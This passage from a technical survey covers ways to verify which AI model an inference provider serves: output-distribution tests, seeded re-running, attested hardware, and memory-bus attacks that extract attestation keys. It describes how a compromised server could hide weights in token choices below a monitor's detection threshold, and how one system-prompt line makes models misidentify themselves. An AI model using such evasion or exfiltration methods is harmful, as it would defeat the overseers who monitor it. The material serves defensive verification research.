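When a language model is asked to pick a random number or colour, it picks some answers more often than others, and the pattern differs from model to model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test on this in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* They asked a service five such questions 50 times each and compared the answer counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source, usually the developer's official service. They tried the test on 16 current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, covering all 240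 ways of substituting one for another. For the four claimed models they studied most closely, the test reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. One audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

Testing the outputs doesn't require the weights, so it works for closed models. A customer can use it to check a reseller against the developer's own service, but not to check the developer. For the developer, the customer can at most compare the service's current answers with last month's, as Gao and colleagues suggest, which would expose an unannounced change.

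The test also flags services that run the right model with different settings. It rejected GPT-6 Sol every time Miao's team gave the model a persona or told it to prefer certain options. Small changes, such as a neutral system prompt, led to rejections in up to 31% of audits of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and more often for some other models. A reseller that adds its own system prompt will therefore look much like one that substitutes a cheaper model, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish the two cases.

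### When the provider substitutes only some answers

A provider that swaps the model on one request in ten is much harder to catch. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) applied the test from *Model Equality Testing* to mixtures of answers from a large Llama model and an 8-bit copy of it. When the copy supplied only 20% of the answers, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest service. With smaller models, it detected the copy less than 20% of the time even when the copy wrote every answer.

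This weakness arises because the test's result is a squared distance. If a fifth of the answers come from the substitute, the expected result is a twenty-fifth of what a full swap would give. If a tenth do, it is a hundredth.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces IRIS, a test that looks for single answers that reveal a substitute model. The test prompts the model for random digits or strings. A classifier trained on answers from known models then scores how unusual each answer would be for the model the customer paid for. If that model would almost never produce a certain string, one appearance of it is strong evidence of substitution, however many genuine answers surround it.

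For a typical pair among 17 commercial models, IRIS needed about 64 queries to rank cheating services above honest ones 95% of the time when the substitute wrote 5% of the answers. It needed about 32 queries at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. Each of these query counts includes about three answers from the substitute. A stricter version of the test, with a fixed limit on false alarms, used 80 queries. When the substitute wrote 30% of the answers, this version caught the mixture 85% of the time on average and flagged honest services 1.7% of the time.

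Those averages leave out 54 of the 272 pairs, which the test could not separate well. Many of these were close relatives, such as two models from the Qwen3 family. This gap matters because a cheating provider would want to serve a cheaper relative. Another limitation is that both IRIS and the test from Miao's team estimated the share of substituted answers in artificial mixtures that the researchers had assembled.

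A provider can also learn to recognise the test, since few customers ask for a random colour 50 times in a row. It can then send the test requests to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Miao's team leave this problem to future work. Asking the model what it is works even worse. Cai's team found that one line in the system prompt, telling the model that it was Meta's LLaMA, was usually enough to make other models misidentify themselves.

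### What log-probabilities would add

If a service returns log-probabilities, a tester can run the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compare the numbers. Cai and colleagues found log-probabilities to be the strongest signal available to software, sensitive enough to expose rounding or a minor version change. The numbers vary slightly between chips and software versions, but a different model changes them more.

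Of 11 services surveyed in March 2025, four, including Anthropic's, returned no log-probabilities, and two returned only one per token. Providers have reason to withhold log-probabilities, which would let customers check a service but can also reveal its model's last layer.

The trade-off is even worse for closed models, because only someone who holds the weights can compute the figures for comparison. A developer that published more log-probabilities would disclose more about its model's last layer. Its customers could then check resellers against the official service, but they still could not check the official service itself.

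### Why the same request gives different answers

Re-running a request and comparing the text can fail as a check even for someone who holds the weights and sets the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its top-scoring token. Cai's team tried this with 100 prompts on two small open models, and the commercial services' answers never exactly matched those from the team's own copies.

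The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The chips that run language models (GPUs) add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip and the software. Providers also process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses a different order for different batch sizes, so a customer's answer can depend on how busy the service was. These tiny differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied for first place. But once one token changes, the model continues from a different text, and the rest of the answer may diverge.

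*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that almost none of this variation is truly random. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, repeatedly ran the same inputs through unmodified versions of two popular inference programs. The results were identical to the last bit whenever the chip type, software versions, number format, division of work between chips and batch size stayed the same. The contents of the other requests in the batch made no difference. The one exception was a routine, used for certain models with rounded weights, that adds partial results in whatever order they arrive.

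A provider could therefore make its answers exactly repeatable by also recording the batch size, a whole number, at each step. The verifier would not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces every bit several types of NVIDIA chip would compute, though the tests used a model with only 4 billion weights. A provider could instead make the arithmetic independent of batch size. According to Cankaya, an earlier attempt reduced a service's throughput by about 20%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own version.

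### Checks that tolerate rounding

If nobody recorded the batch size, the verifier needs a check that tolerates rounding differences but no others. In TOPLOC, one such method, the provider saves the largest numbers in the model's last hidden state and their positions. The verifier runs the same text through its own copy of the model and checks that the numbers nearly agree. A provider of a closed model should send these numbers only to a verifier who already has the weights, because they reveal the hidden state in the model's own coordinates, which nobody can determine by querying the model.

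*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out a flaw in this approach. Matching numbers show that someone ran the text through the model, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could have a cheap model write the answer, then run that answer through the real model and record genuine fingerprints. This would still save money, because reading a finished text takes much less computing than writing one.

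A fixed seed closes this gap. The seed is a number that determines all the random draws in an answer. One common sampling method uses it to add a random bonus to the model's score for each possible next token, then picks the token with the highest total. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the seed gives them bonuses of 0.10, 1.09 and 0.30. The totals are 2.10, 2.09 and 0.30, so the method picks the first token. Rounding could change the pick to the second token by lowering the first score by 0.01 and raising the second by 0.01, but only a different model or a dishonest server would produce the third.

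The verifier feeds the request and the finished answer through the model in one pass, which gives the scores at every position, and works out which token the seed would have selected at each. It does this instead of generating the answer again because a single mismatch, even with an honest provider, would make the rest of the text diverge. Rinberg's team estimate that the single pass uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently as generating the text.

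In parallel work, Karvonen and colleagues developed a method of this kind called Token-DiFR. Rinberg's team report that it requires no extra data from the provider and that, within 300 tokens, it rates a random sample from a 4-bit copy as more suspicious than one from the original more than 99.9% of the time. A variant that also compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values needs only two tokens.

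Mismatches are still common even when the provider is honest. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens from four open models differed from the token the seed prescribed, and between 41% and 87% of answers contained at least one such token. On three of the four models, a verifier who required identical text would wrongly accuse an honest provider on most answers.

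Re-running the model detects partial substitution much better than testing outputs does. The verifier can pick ordinary answers after customers have received them, so the provider cannot recognise a test and treat it differently. If one answer in ten comes from a substitute model, a random sample of 44 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If the rate is one in a hundred, the sample must be 459 answers. The provider must have fixed the seeds and its record of the answers before the verifier picks, or it could change them to pass the check.

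### Re-running as a guard against theft

Rinberg's team designed their check to keep weights secret. They assume an attacker has taken over the server that runs the model and wants to send the weights to an accomplice outside. The provider would notice a terabyte file being sent out, but it cannot stop the server from sending answers. So the attacker hides the weights in the answers, choosing among plausible next tokens so that each choice encodes a few bits.

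They define security as a game. A random string of bits stands for the weights. The corrupted server sees this string and the seed, and writes an answer. A warden, who knows the seed but not the string, accepts or rejects the answer. If the answer is accepted, the accomplice tries to reconstruct the string from it. The warden's rule is secure if it rarely rejects honest answers and the accomplice does hardly better than guessing. In another version, the attack is harder because the accomplice doesn't know the seed.

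How much an attacker can send depends on how many answers the warden would accept. If the warden accepts eight different answers to a request, the choice between them can carry at most three bits. The attacker can send nothing at a position where the seed and the model leave only one acceptable token. The team found that rounding left more than one possible token at only about 2% of positions. Without a warden, a server choosing freely among 100,000 tokens could send nearly 17 bits at every position.

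The team tested this on 500 prompts from real conversations, with four open models. For Qwen3-30B, the check cut what an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of the unmonitored amount. With a terabyte of weights and about a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing the weights would take more than 200 days instead of one, and by then the model may be out of date. The 0.5% is an upper limit, and the team expect real attacks to send less. The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper gives it as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. The number of false alarms to investigate could therefore differ by up to a hundredfold.

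The guarantee also requires the verification server to be honest and uncompromised. The provider must keep a tamper-proof log of every request, answer and seed, and must choose which answers to re-run in a way the attacker can neither predict nor influence. Every message leaving the data centre must match a request that came in. The attacker must have no other way to get the weights out, such as through the timing of replies or on a stolen disk.

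### Catching a patient thief

A thief with plenty of time can leak so slowly that no single answer looks suspicious. But if a check has even a small chance of a false alarm on each answer, checking enough answers will eventually raise one. Rinberg's team left each provider to decide how to combine evidence across answers. Ortega-Fernandez's team later worked out a method for doing this.

Their monitor looks for answers in which the server didn't use the prescribed token even though that token had won by a clear margin. Rounding seldom causes such departures. The monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose 10% of honest answers contain a departure. The monitor might multiply the score by 2.8 after an answer that contains one and by 0.8 after an answer that doesn't. For an honest server these factors average 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. If a thief causes departures in half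 the answers, the score more than doubles every two answers and passes 200 within about 14 answers.

Such a score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 on honest traffic, however long the monitor runs. Allowing another 0.5% for the chance that the honest rate was misjudged brings the total risk of a false alarm to 1%. The real monitor averages seven such scores, each for a different margin. Its guarantee holds only while live traffic resembles the honest traffic used to calibrate it, so a change in the serving software or in what customers ask would mean calibrating it again.

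When the thief did not know the seed, the monitor raised an alarm in all 1,000 simulated streams for every model, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and it never raised one on honest traffic. The earlier classifier, set to raise an alarm at the first token it rated dangerous, caught none of these thieves and raised an alarm on every honest stream. It rated a token dangerous only if the token both conflicted with the seed and fell outside the model's top few choices. The thieves always chose tokens near the top, while honest sampling sometimes picks an unusual one.

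A thief who knows the seed can confine the hidden message to near-ties, where honest mismatches also occur. The table gives the fastest such leak that the team tried on each model.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Hidden bits per token | Streams caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.046 | 1.7% |
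| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.030 | 0% |

The two models on which the thief went undetected are mixtures of experts, and their honest mismatches are more frequent and have wider margins. The team cautions that four models are too few to conclude that the architecture is the cause.

At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens, more than ten days of all OpenRouter traffic. Leaking a 256-bit cryptographic key would take only about 8,400 tokens, a few dozen ordinary answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say that limiting leaks to such a slow rate could delay the theft of the weights long enough to matter but would not protect small secrets. Cankaya argues for exact re-running partly because it would remove the mismatches that occur without cheating, which otherwise conceal the thief's.

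### Who may hold the weights

Every form of re-running puts the weights on a second machine, and somebody has to run it.

The provider's own security team is the simplest choice, and the one Rinberg's team have in mind. No outsider sees anything. The second machine needs no connection to customers and sends out little except alarms, so the provider can cut it off from the network almost completely. But it holds another full copy of the weights and the customer conversations it is checking. A thief who took it over would get both and could also turn off the alarm. This arrangement also doesn't help customers who distrust the provider, because they would have to trust the provider's report of the result.

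An outside examiner working on site at the provider could produce better evidence. The examiner would check the weights against the published commitment, pick answers at random, preferably from customers' own records, and re-run them on a machine whose software the examiner had inspected. If the provider supplied both the sample and the machine, it could arrange for everything to match. Using an examiner makes the test more independent but adds a person and a machine through which the weights could leak. A criminal or a foreign state could bribe, threaten or impersonate the examiner.

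The provider can reduce that risk by keeping the weights on a machine on its own premises with no outgoing connection, and letting the examiner take away only a verdict. This is hard to arrange. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that outside evaluators often have limited resources and little insight into how developers build their models. It also describes a talk on audits that would not require developers to hand over their models or auditors to hand over their confidential tests. Such audits depend on attested hardware or similar tools.

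Two rival states cannot agree on an examiner they both trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, proposes using a guarded facility instead. Devices on the data centre's network cables would record its traffic and give the verifying state only signed hashes of the records, which the inspected state would keep. Later the verifying state would choose some hashes at random, and the inspected state would load the matching records into a sealed computing environment on the site. That environment would re-run the work and release only an answer in a form agreed beforehand, such as whether the output came from a permitted model.

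In this design, devices from different supply chains would repeat each other's calculations, so no chip would need the trust of both sides. Guards of mixed backgrounds would watch the building. Checking random samples would be enough because Cankaya assumes a cheater would want to stay in the agreement and so could not risk being caught even once.

The verifying state would never hold the weights, but its equipment would sit close to them. Cankaya expects a hostile verifier to try smuggling data out through the cable that carries the hashes, by radio or sound, or by corrupting inspectors. The draft's defences include placing sensors around the building and giving the inspected state a copy of everything the recording devices send out. If these defences limited any hidden leak to 1,000 bits a second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to escape, but a page describing a secret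 training method would take less than a minute. Cankaya does not claim to have solved these problems, calls the draft's account of the threats under-developed, and published it to attract corrections.

Mismatches that occur without cheating would be more dangerous here than in a commercial audit. A failed match doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a faulty chip or a bug in the checking software. If the states excuse failed matches too readily, a cheat can blame the equipment, but if they treat every one as a violation, false accusations will soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya wants both sides to list the usual false alarms in advance and agree on how to investigate any other mismatch.

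## Attested hardware

Every form of re-running gives somebody a second copy of the weights. Attested hardware avoids this because the model runs once, inside a trusted execution environment. The processor signs a statement about the software it loaded there, and the verifier checks the signature without needing the weights or the computing power to repeat the run.

When a model's owner rents another company's computers, the environment has to hide the weights from that company. A provider that runs its own model on its own machines already has the weights, but the environment has to prevent it from tampering with the program or misreporting what the program did.

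### From start-up to key release

Most recent systems use a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment large enough to hold a complete operating system and its programs. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the rest of the computer never receives. The company that owns the computer can start or stop the virtual machine but should not be able to read its contents.

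At start-up the processor hashes the software it loads, and the result is called the measurement. A program inside the environment can request a signed copy of the measurement and attach a short value of its own, such as a public key or another hash. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) explains that on Intel machines a small separate program, the quoting enclave, signs the measurement with a key that Intel has certified. Intel calls the signed document a quote.

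The verifier sends a fresh random number, which the quote must include, so that nobody can replay an old quote. The verifier then checks that the certificates lead back to Intel, that Intel has not revoked them, and that the measurement matches the expected value.

If the software is open source and its build is reproducible, meaning that everyone who compiles the source gets the same file, the verifier can compute the expected hash independently. If the software is secret, the vendor has to supply the hash. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that the verifier then learns only that something with that hash is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to read the source. They also want a way to confirm that the compiled program matches it, because whoever controls the build could add a function that copies out the weights or the customers' prompts.

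While these checks happen, the weights stay encrypted in ordinary storage. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the program in the environment generates a temporary pair of keys, attaches the public one to its signed statement, and sends the statement to a server that holds the key to the weights. If the measurement is the approved one, the server encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key. Only the program in that environment has the matching private key, so only it can decrypt the weights. A modified program would have a different measurement and get no key.

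Security depends heavily on where the key server runs. The cloud company's own key service is the easiest choice, but an intruder who took over the model owner's administrator account could edit one policy and decrypt the weights. An owner can avoid this by running a key server on its own machine, but that server then has to check attestations correctly and communicate safely over an outside network. In the strictest arrangement, which RAND's top two security levels require, the key is generated inside a trusted execution environment and never leaves it.

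### Following one request

GPUs are separate from the main processor, so the protection has to extend to them. NVIDIA added a confidential mode with its H100 chip but has published little about how the mode works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces it together from patents, open driver code and experiments.

Each GPU contains a secret key that NVIDIA burned into it at the factory. Software in the confidential virtual machine asks the GPU for a signed report, which holds 64 records of hashes of its firmware, settings and other items. The software checks the signature through a chain of five certificates leading back to NVIDIA, then compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. The virtual machine and the GPU also agree on keys to encrypt data sent between them.

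After checking the attestation, the customer's program encrypts each question with a public key from the attestation and sends it over the network. The serving software inside the virtual machine decrypts the question, turns it into tokens, encrypts the tokens and puts them in a buffer that the host computer can see. The GPU fetches them, decrypts them into its protected memory and does the arithmetic there. The answer returns by the same route. The software sends the weights to the GPU only once, when it loads the model.

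| Where the weights are | Their form | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | Encrypted | Whoever controls the key |
| Confidential virtual machine | Readable inside it, encrypted in the computer's memory chips | The software inside, and any administrator who can log in |
| Buffer between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Nobody without the session keys |
| GPU's protected memory | Readable | The GPU's own circuits and NVIDIA's firmware |

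The administrator in the second row is easy to overlook. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, and Schambach's team note that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line with full privileges inside a confidential virtual machine. The processor's attestation would still pass. ENCLAVEX therefore measures the AI application separately, gives the decryption keys only to that application, and disables the operating system's functions for copying out memory.

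On an ordinary GPU the host can also read the memory and control settings directly. Gu's team scanned about four million addresses on an H100 in confidential mode. Of these, 99.78% returned zero, which suggests the mode blocks this access, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA doesn't document most of these settings, so the team could not tell whether those 1,042 matter and asked the company to explain them.

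Some designs leave the GPU outside the protected area. In *Veriattn*, the system in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026), an ordinary GPU does the heavy arithmetic and a trusted environment on the main processor checks the results. This can catch a wrong computation, but the design leaves model secrecy as a separate problem, so whoever operates the GPU can still get the weights.

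### Covering the weights and the answer

A valid attestation of this kind still doesn't show which model wrote an answer. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the program inside the environment is a generic loader. It cannot contain the owner's secrets, because anyone can reverse-engineer it. The same loader can run many different models, so a provider could start the approved loader, pass every check, and load a cheaper model.

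The attestation therefore has to cover the weights. Imamura outlines one way to do this, in which a fully open-source server hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the signed evidence. The verifier can trust that hash after reading the server's code and confirming that this exact code is running. If the hash matches the one the developer published earlier, the provider has loaded the promised weights.

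The signature also has to cover the particular question and answer, or a provider could attach a genuine attestation to text from another model. In *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), the program in the environment computes the output itself, then signs a statement containing the hashes of the model, the input and the output. The verifier knows from the measurement that the program signs only what it has computed, so it can conclude that the three hashes belong together. Verifying the statement takes a few certificate checks, however large the model is.

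Duddu's team tested the system with six small models, from 12,290 to 14.7 million parameters, inside SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single program. The system added between 40% and 3,955% to the time per answer. The largest increase was for a model that needed only 0.75 milliseconds to answer, and most of it came from the 29 milliseconds the hardware took to produce its signature.

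The team's remedy is to create a signing key when the environment starts, have the hardware attest that key once, and then sign each answer with ordinary software in under 5 milliseconds. The paper gives the remaining overhead as 0.17% to 1.17%, but the times printed beside those figures work out to 17% to 117%, so the percentages are a hundred times too small. For the largest model, hashing the inputs took 97 of the remaining 102 milliseconds, and this mainly meant hashing the whole model again for every request.

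*PAL\*M* applies the same idea to language models. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) ran it on an Intel TDX virtual machine with an H100 GPU. The signed record of one answer contains hashes of the prompt, weights, tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and answer, along with the GPU's attestation. For a conversation, it also contains a hash of the chat history.

The results again depend on how often the system hashes the weights. Llama-3.1-8B, a 15-gigabyte model, took 14.5 seconds to handle one prompt without the added measurements and 43.3 seconds with them. Hashing took 27 of the extra seconds, and producing the CPU and GPU evidence took less than one. The paper reports an overhead of 66% because it divides the extra time by the longer total. Relative to the original time, the overhead is 198%.

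In a session of 50 prompts, the system hashed the weights only once, and the extra time was about 13% for Llama and 4% and 7% for two smaller models. At the same speed, hashing the 800 gigabytes of Llama 4 Maverick would take about 24 minutes, which is tolerable at start-up but too slow to repeat for every request.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that hashes the weights once, at start-up. Each later signature covers that hash, the private inputs, the fixed system prompt and the output. Hashing once is safe only if the weights then stay in protected memory, because anyone who controls the computer could alter a file on disk between uses.

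A record like this covers most of what a provider could quietly change. Rounding the weights changes their hash, and a swapped system prompt is detectable if the record includes the prompt. *PAL\*M*'s definition of a single answer does not include temperature or other sampling settings, so a verifier who cares about those has to find them in the measured program and check that the provider cannot change them from outside.

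The verifier receives only hashes of the secret items. As Imamura notes, a hash hides its content only if the content is too varied to guess. Nobody will guess a file of weights, but if a short secret answer could only be "yes" or "no", anyone with its hash could try both.

### What it costs to run large models

The most detailed recent figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), by Asad and Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai. They ran each workload twice on the same computer, which had eight B200 GPUs, and changed only whether the confidential protections were on. The protections reduced throughput by about 1% to 3% on well-configured systems and by 30% to 40% with the software as shipped.

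The gap between those figures comes from how the main processor sends commands to the GPU. The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed, but confidential mode encrypts every command, which raises the time to send one from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid ran a 9-billion-parameter model in vLLM, a popular serving program, which sent about 185 commands for each round of tokens. This added 2.3 milliseconds to each 4.5-millisecond round, so throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. That test handled only eight requests at once. In larger batches the same delay is spread over more tokens, and they expect throughput to fall by closer to 15%.

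The other large slowdown was in SGLang, another serving program. It normally copies finished tokens back from the GPU while the GPU computes the next ones. Confidential mode forced the GPU to wait for each copy, and throughput fell by 34% to 39%. A patch that moves the copying into the background removed nearly all of the loss.

Confidential mode adds a further overhead when a large model is spread over several GPUs, because it encrypts the intermediate results the chips exchange. With answers of about 2,000 tokens, MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture of experts with 229 billion parameters, lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and 3% on eight. With answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs was 14%, because most of the encrypted traffic occurs while the model processes the prompt.

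Measurements of the performance loss on NVIDIA's earlier chips vary just as widely. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) reports a loss on an H100 of about 7% for Llama-3.1-8B and close to zero for the 70-billion-parameter version. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), the throughput gap between protected and unprotected inference stayed fairly stable as load increased, but the larger of two models could handle fewer simultaneous requests when protected. Schambach's team measured a much bigger loss on an H200.

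| GPUs | Model and set-up | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* |
| One H200 | Llama-3.1-8B, batches of 64 down to 1 | 35% to 63% | Schambach and colleagues |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, software as shipped | 34% to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | Typically about 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
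| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched software | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched software | 3% | Asad and Grunseid |

Schambach's team call their system's overhead negligible compared with a virtual machine that already runs in confidential mode. The 35% to 63% overhead comes from confidential mode itself. The rows come from different software and different loads, so they don't show that protecting newer chips adds less overhead. They do suggest that when a provider refuses attestation because of a 35% penalty, most of that penalty may come from its software.

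Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation or the time it takes to start a confidential virtual machine. Confidential mode also slows loading. Data reached the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes a second, compared with 51.6 without it, so filling one GPU with 150 gigabytes of weights would take about 43 seconds instead of 3. The delay matters little for a model that stays loaded for days, but more for a service that keeps switching between models.

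### A commercial service: Cohere

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* documents Model Vault Encrypted, a service that runs an AI company's models for customers inside trusted execution environments. A small program on the customer's computer checks the attestation before sending anything. For machines with AMD processors, this program checks the processor's evidence itself and relies on NVIDIA's online service for the GPU. For machines with Intel processors, Intel's attestation service checks the evidence and issues a token that expires within minutes.

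The attestation covers the firmware, the operating system kernel, the serving program, the policy for which software containers may run, and the GPU's firmware and driver. Cohere publishes the source code and the expected measurements, and says outsiders can rebuild the software and compare the measurements. A customer who does so has good evidence that a known program is handling its data and that Cohere cannot read the traffic.

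Cohere's list of measured items does not include the weights. The measurements might cover them indirectly if Cohere packs them into a container that the policy fixes, but Cohere doesn't claim this in its documentation. Every response comes with an attestation certificate, which Cohere describes as evidence about the policy, processor, GPU and software. Cohere does not mention a signature over the question and answer.

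The customer can still be fairly sure that the program in the attested environment sent the answer, because the answer arrives over an encrypted connection that ends there. That doesn't help a regulator who later receives the text from the customer, since the customer could have altered it. Cohere built the service to protect the customer's data, and it does that well, but it provides little evidence of the model's identity.

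### Testing a secret model inside the environment

Trusted execution environments can also help outside evaluators test a model that its owner won't hand over. *ManaTEE* (Sun and Choi) presents an open-source tool that TikTok began developing in 2024. The owner and the evaluator agree on a test script, and the tool loads the script and the model into a trusted execution environment. The environment runs the script, then signs the results together with a fresh random number and hashes of the model and the script. The evaluator then knows that this script produced these results on this model, without seeing the weights.

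Sun and Choi's claim that even a malicious script cannot get the model out seems too strong. The results have to leave the environment, and a script that can write anything into them could include parts of the model. The owner is protected mainly by reading the script before agreeing to it and limiting what it may output. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly require the inference program to do nothing with the decrypted weights beyond what inference needs.

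The signed results don't show that the same model answers the public. If the provider also attests its answers in the way *PAL\*M* does, the model's hash links those answers to the results. Duddu's team propose such chains, in which one signed statement shows that a model reached a certain accuracy and another shows that the same model produced a given output.

Researchers call this property attestation. A hash identifies a file but doesn't show how the model behaves, which is usually what the verifier cares about. In Imamura's version, an inspection program with public code runs inside a trusted execution environment, examines a secret item, and signs a statement linking the item's hash to the verdict. The item could be a file of weights, and the verdict a score for how well the model resists malicious instructions hidden in text. The developer needs to run the inspection only once and can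 reuse the signed statement wherever it deploys the same weights. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a similar scheme for running AI safety benchmarks while protecting both the proprietary model and sensitive data.

With a certificate of this sort, a developer could still run twenty tests and publish only the three that went well. Imamura proposes that the verifier name the required test and its settings in advance and reject anything else. Imamura's prototype only runs a security checker on Python scripts, but the paper describes testing a language model on a confidential GPU as a hypothetical example.

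The same approach may help providers whose serving software is also a trade secret. They can compile it inside a trusted execution environment, which signs a statement linking the hash of the source code to the measurement of the compiled program. An attested inspection of the same source can then show that the program has certain properties. This gives weaker assurance than reading the code, because the verifier has to trust the inspection tools to find whatever matters.

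### Whom the verifier has to trust

Hardware attestation requires trusting the chip maker. Intel or AMD certifies the processor's signing key, and a verifier has no independent way to tell a genuine key from one the manufacturer certified by mistake or under pressure. Anyone who obtained a genuine signing key could attest to a computation that never took place.

NVIDIA is in an even stronger position, since it certifies the GPU's key, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values, and runs the service that reports which certificates it has revoked. Gu's team found that most of the relevant firmware is closed. They could not determine which of two components inside the GPU produces the attestation, because an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents conflict. They argue that this doesn't affect security, since both components lie within the trusted boundary, all of which the verifier has to trust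 anyway.

Formal proofs don't remove this dependence on the hardware. Chantasantitam and colleagues used an automated prover to check that nobody can forge or replay *PAL\*M*'s messages, but the proof assumes that the Intel and NVIDIA hardware works as described. It also excludes physical attacks and leaks through side effects such as timing.

Customers who already buy computing from these companies may find it reasonable to trust them. Rival states will find this much harder, especially if they believe the American government can influence American chip makers.

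It also matters who has physical control of the machine. Because researchers have extracted signing keys from machines they could physically handle, Imamura recommends that a neutral third party host the attested builds and audits, and suggests large cloud companies. This advice is hard to apply to proving the origin of answers, because the provider is the party with a reason to cheat, and big providers often run their own data centres. A provider that moved its model to a neutral cloud would give customers better evidence, but it would then rely on the same hardware to keep its weights secret from the cloud company.

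Attestations can also become invalid. When a chip maker discovers a flaw, it issues new firmware and revokes the old version, and any certificate signed under the old version then fails the check. Imamura's remedy is to rerun the computation on an updated machine, which works for a safety test. But a regulator holding a year-old attested answer would have to ask the provider to reproduce it, which brings back the rounding problem and requires the provider to have kept the model, settings and random seed.

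## Attacks on attested hardware and what they expose

A verifier who accepts an attested answer relies on a signing key inside a chip. If the model runs on someone else's computer, its owner relies on the same chip to keep the weights secret, so one flaw can defeat both protections. An attacker who extracts the signing key can attest to computations that never took place, and an attacker who can read the protected memory can copy the weights.

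A thief with a stolen signing key could also get the weights by forging an attestation for the approved software. The key server cannot tell a well-made forgery from a real attestation, so the thief could receive the key that decrypts the weights. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a similar attack on Secret Network, a blockchain whose computers share a secret inside enclaves, the protected areas that Intel's SGX creates. Researchers joined the blockchain's test network with a forged attestation and received that secret.

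The stolen key can come from any genuine server, including one the thief bought second-hand. Guards around the owner's data centre don't help if the key server accepts attestations from every chip the manufacturer has certified.

### Attacks on the memory bus

Confidential modes encrypt the data that crosses the memory bus, the wires connecting a server's processor to its memory chips. In autumn 2025 two university teams published three attacks on this encryption. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and the memory, so the attacker had to be able to open the server.

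The cheapest attack, Battering RAM, used a board that cost about $50. The board behaves normally while the server starts, so the server passes its trust checks. Later, the board redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. Its inventors, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), say this lets them corrupt encrypted memory or replay its old contents. The attack worked against SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where most of the team work, says the team extracted sensitive information from protected servers and that the attack leaves no trace. The university says attackers might reach a data centre's motherboards through maintenance staff or government surveillance.

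WireTap's board only records traffic. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built it from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they used it to extract SGX's attestation key within 45 minutes. This attack also worked only on DDR4 servers.

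On 28 October 2025 the same group announced TEE.fail, an attack that works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, say earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They extracted the key that certifies attestations for both SGX and TDX, which let them sign any report they liked. The machines they took the key from had Intel's best trust status, UpToDate, and a forged TDX report with nonsensical measurements still passed at that level.

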